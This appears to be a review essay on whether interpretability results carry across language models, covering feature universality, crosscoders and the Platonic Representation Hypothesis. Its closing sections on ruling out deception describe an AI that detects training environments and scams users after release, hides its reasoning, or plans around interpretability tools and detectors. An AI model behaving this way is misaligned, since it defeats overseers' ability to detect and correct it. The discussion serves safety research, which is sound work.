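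The low percentages may understate how much the models share, because each model could spread the same feature over different neurons. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore compared features. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in another that was active on the most similar tokens. They then discarded pairs that concerned only punctuation and the like, pairs that shared no top keyword, and cases where several features had the same partner. This usually left about 20% of the pairs.

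The remaining features had similar arrangements in the two models. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, similarity was 0.70 out of 1 on one measure, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. On a measure that compares the distances between features, it was only 0.195, though still far above chance. Researchers can therefore learn something about the larger model from the smaller one, but only for a minority of features, and the two models come from the same family.

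Researchers can also train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on two models at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) used this method to compare a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one, which uses all its neurons on every token. It found 18,940 shared features and 910 that only the mixture-of-experts model had. The paper warns that the standard way of training a crosscoder overestimates how much two models share when their activity is very different, so the large number of shared features may not be strong support for universality. This bias would be most serious when comparing a current model with a much more capable one.

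Trott's own experiment is closer to what a theory-first researcher would want, because it found a trend with model size. Trott studied attention heads that look at the previous token, in nine training runs at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In every run, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, though their positions in the network varied more. In larger models they appeared earlier, developed faster and focused more strongly on the previous token. Researchers could extrapolate this trend and test it on a bigger model. But few components are as simple or as obviously useful as these heads, so the heads are a poor guide to whatever makes a model honest.

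### Whether better models become more alike

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. It gives three reasons: fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. If this is right, then contrary to the worry about unfamiliar concepts, a more capable AI should have concepts that are more familiar to someone who has studied its predecessors.

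Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. They also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model placed closest to it and the ten other captions that a language model placed closest to its caption, then counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest average share that matched was 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is a lot.

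Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity between models go up just because the models are larger. Wider networks have more dimensions in which chance resemblances can occur, and deeper ones have more layers to search for the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled which caption went with which image and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which things are close together, but not on the whole layout of their representations.

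In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) think this overemphasizes the difference between local and global structure. They joined all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links, then compared the links across models. Better models had more of these links in common too. Their exact distances matched much less closely, both between neighbours and across the whole network. This could matter in practice because copying a feature's direction from one model to another by a simple rotation requires the distances to match.

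Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) make the most damaging criticism in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images and captions, and the agreement between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car might be the only other car. In a large one, its nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make. When they compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement held steady, so the models do share broad categories. But recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, and their agreement with vision models has levelled off.

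Agreement between language models matters more for interpretability, and it is much stronger. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models ordered items within a category almost identically, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. It therefore seems reasonable to expect many findings about concepts to carry over between current language models. However, these models learned from much the same text, and a future AI may learn a great deal from acting in the world. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for models that predict the effects of actions.

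Soares could accept even complete convergence on concepts, because he expects capable systems to think in similar ways. Many kinds of training lead systems towards the same accurate ways of reasoning, but he thinks nothing comparable leads their objectives towards what developers want. He calls the objective a "free parameter", so knowing a mechanism doesn't by itself settle what a system aims at. Suppose researchers find the part of an AI that scores plans, and in every case they study, the score is high when a plan both helps users and makes them feel helped. They can't tell from this whether the AI aims to help people or to please them, and finding the same mechanism in another AI wouldn't settle it. Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the kind of similarity measure used to support the Platonic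 hypothesis can't resolve it.

### Carrying over the methods instead

Researchers may not need old findings to hold in new models if their methods still work. Gurnee and colleagues describe two possibilities. If circuits recur across models, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of them and consult it for each new model. If every model is different, studying any one of them in detail by hand is less worthwhile, and researchers should concentrate on automated methods that they can apply to each new model.

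Methods have carried over better than findings so far. Researchers first used sparse autoencoders on very small language models and later on GPT-4, although they had to train a new autoencoder for each model. If they could examine a dangerous system before anyone used it, unfamiliar concepts would be less of a problem, because a new autoencoder could find them. The examination would help less if the system kept learning afterward and its internal workings changed.

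Developers would also need a reason to trust the method on the new system. They could test the method by training a secret goal into a current model and seeing whether it finds the goal. That test is less reassuring if the new system is much better at hiding goals than the current model.

### The inputs behind an explanation

Both findings and methods depend on the inputs researchers use, which was the main point of testingthewaters's response to Goodfire in November 2026. People wanted interpretability partly because models behave unexpectedly in new situations, and they hoped it would reveal problems in advance, even in models that didn't exist yet. An explanation based on ordinary documents may not reveal such problems. testingthewaters wants tests on strings known to make models behave strangely, and on the instructions and constitutions that developers emphasize late in training. It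 is also unclear whether results from open models apply to leading companies' models, because those companies don't publish their models' designs.

A larger sample helps only up to a point. If a situation comes up once in 100 billion tokens, a sample of 10 billion has about a 10% chance of including it. The evidence for universality has the same weakness. Lan and colleagues matched the Gemma models' features on 22,500 tokens, so a feature active once in a million tokens would probably not have appeared. They report that other samples gave similar results, but those results also mainly describe common features.

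*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, argues that even complete knowledge of an AI's internals may not help predict what it will do in situations that have never occurred, because there may be no quicker way to predict an AI than to run it. Ecologists have similar trouble predicting what an invasive species will do. According to the essay, predictions that hold in new conditions are narrow and usually come from simple models based on sound principles.

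One of its examples is R. A. Fisher's explanation of why most species produce about equal numbers of males and females. Every child has one father and one mother, so in a population of 20 males and 80 females, the average male has four times as many children as the average female. Parents who tend to have sons therefore get more grandchildren, and males become more common until the numbers are equal. This prediction applies to species nobody has examined and requires very little knowledge of how their bodies work.

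A commenter replied that details of a mechanism can also lead to broad predictions. Researchers might discover that part of an AI checks whether it is still in a training environment. If they changed the result of the check and the AI began trying to scam people, they would have learned something important about its behaviour after release. The commenter called this picture unrealistically optimistic, but it seems a good answer in principle, because the researchers would know what the AI's good behaviour depended on without having seen the AI in the real world. This would work only if they found the check and the AI had no second one that they had missed.

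### Ruling out deception

Nanda doubts that researchers could ever be confident they had missed nothing. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (May 2025), he argued that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests are on track to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He had once believed that interpretability could, because it seemed much harder for a deceptive AI to fake its thoughts than to tell its developers what they want to hear.

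Nanda now thinks interpretability has equally serious problems. Its tools make errors, and nobody has the right answers to check them against. Models seem to contain many messy special cases alongside their clearer mechanisms, and a clever AI might learn to make its thinking unreadable. Finding a deceptive mechanism could be good evidence of deception, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. He is less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve, since they could make breakthroughs he can't foresee.

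He still wants the research to continue, because AI systems will be dangerous before they are superintelligent, and a method that works only on those earlier systems can still be valuable. Interpretability can also be one safeguard among several. Suppose tests of behaviour miss 10% of deceptive models and an interpretability tool misses 30%. If these failures are unrelated, 3% of deceptive models get past both. If the tool misses every model that the tests miss, the figure stays at 10%. A very capable AI that understood both safeguards might make the second case more likely.

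One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for more like 20–50% of the tiny parts of models that researchers try to explain. Another concern was that many mechanisms that make sense separately could do something unexpected together.

Someone else compared safeguards to extra pieces in chess, since a person can beat the program Stockfish if it starts without its queen. Someone replied that Stockfish learned ordinary chess, whereas a superintelligence would know about interpretability tools and could plan around them. Chess programmers have trained a version of another program, Leela, to play without its queen. Commenters put its rating between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time allowed, which is far above an average player's. How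 well a safeguard works on an AI that isn't prepared for it may therefore be weak evidence of how well it would work on an AI that is.

Another commenter thought interpretability researchers have an easier task than Nanda supposes, because an AI that is already close to aligned might help people align its successor, which might in turn help with the next. Developers would then need to know only whether deception was rising or falling between generations, though the commenter said this depended on further assumptions.

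One necessary assumption is that the detector works about equally well on each generation. Suppose 20% of the first generation's answers are deceptive and the detector catches 90% of those, so it flags 18% of all answers. In the next generation, 40% are deceptive, but the detector catches only 30% of those, so it flags 12% of all answers. The developers conclude that deception has fallen, even though it has doubled.
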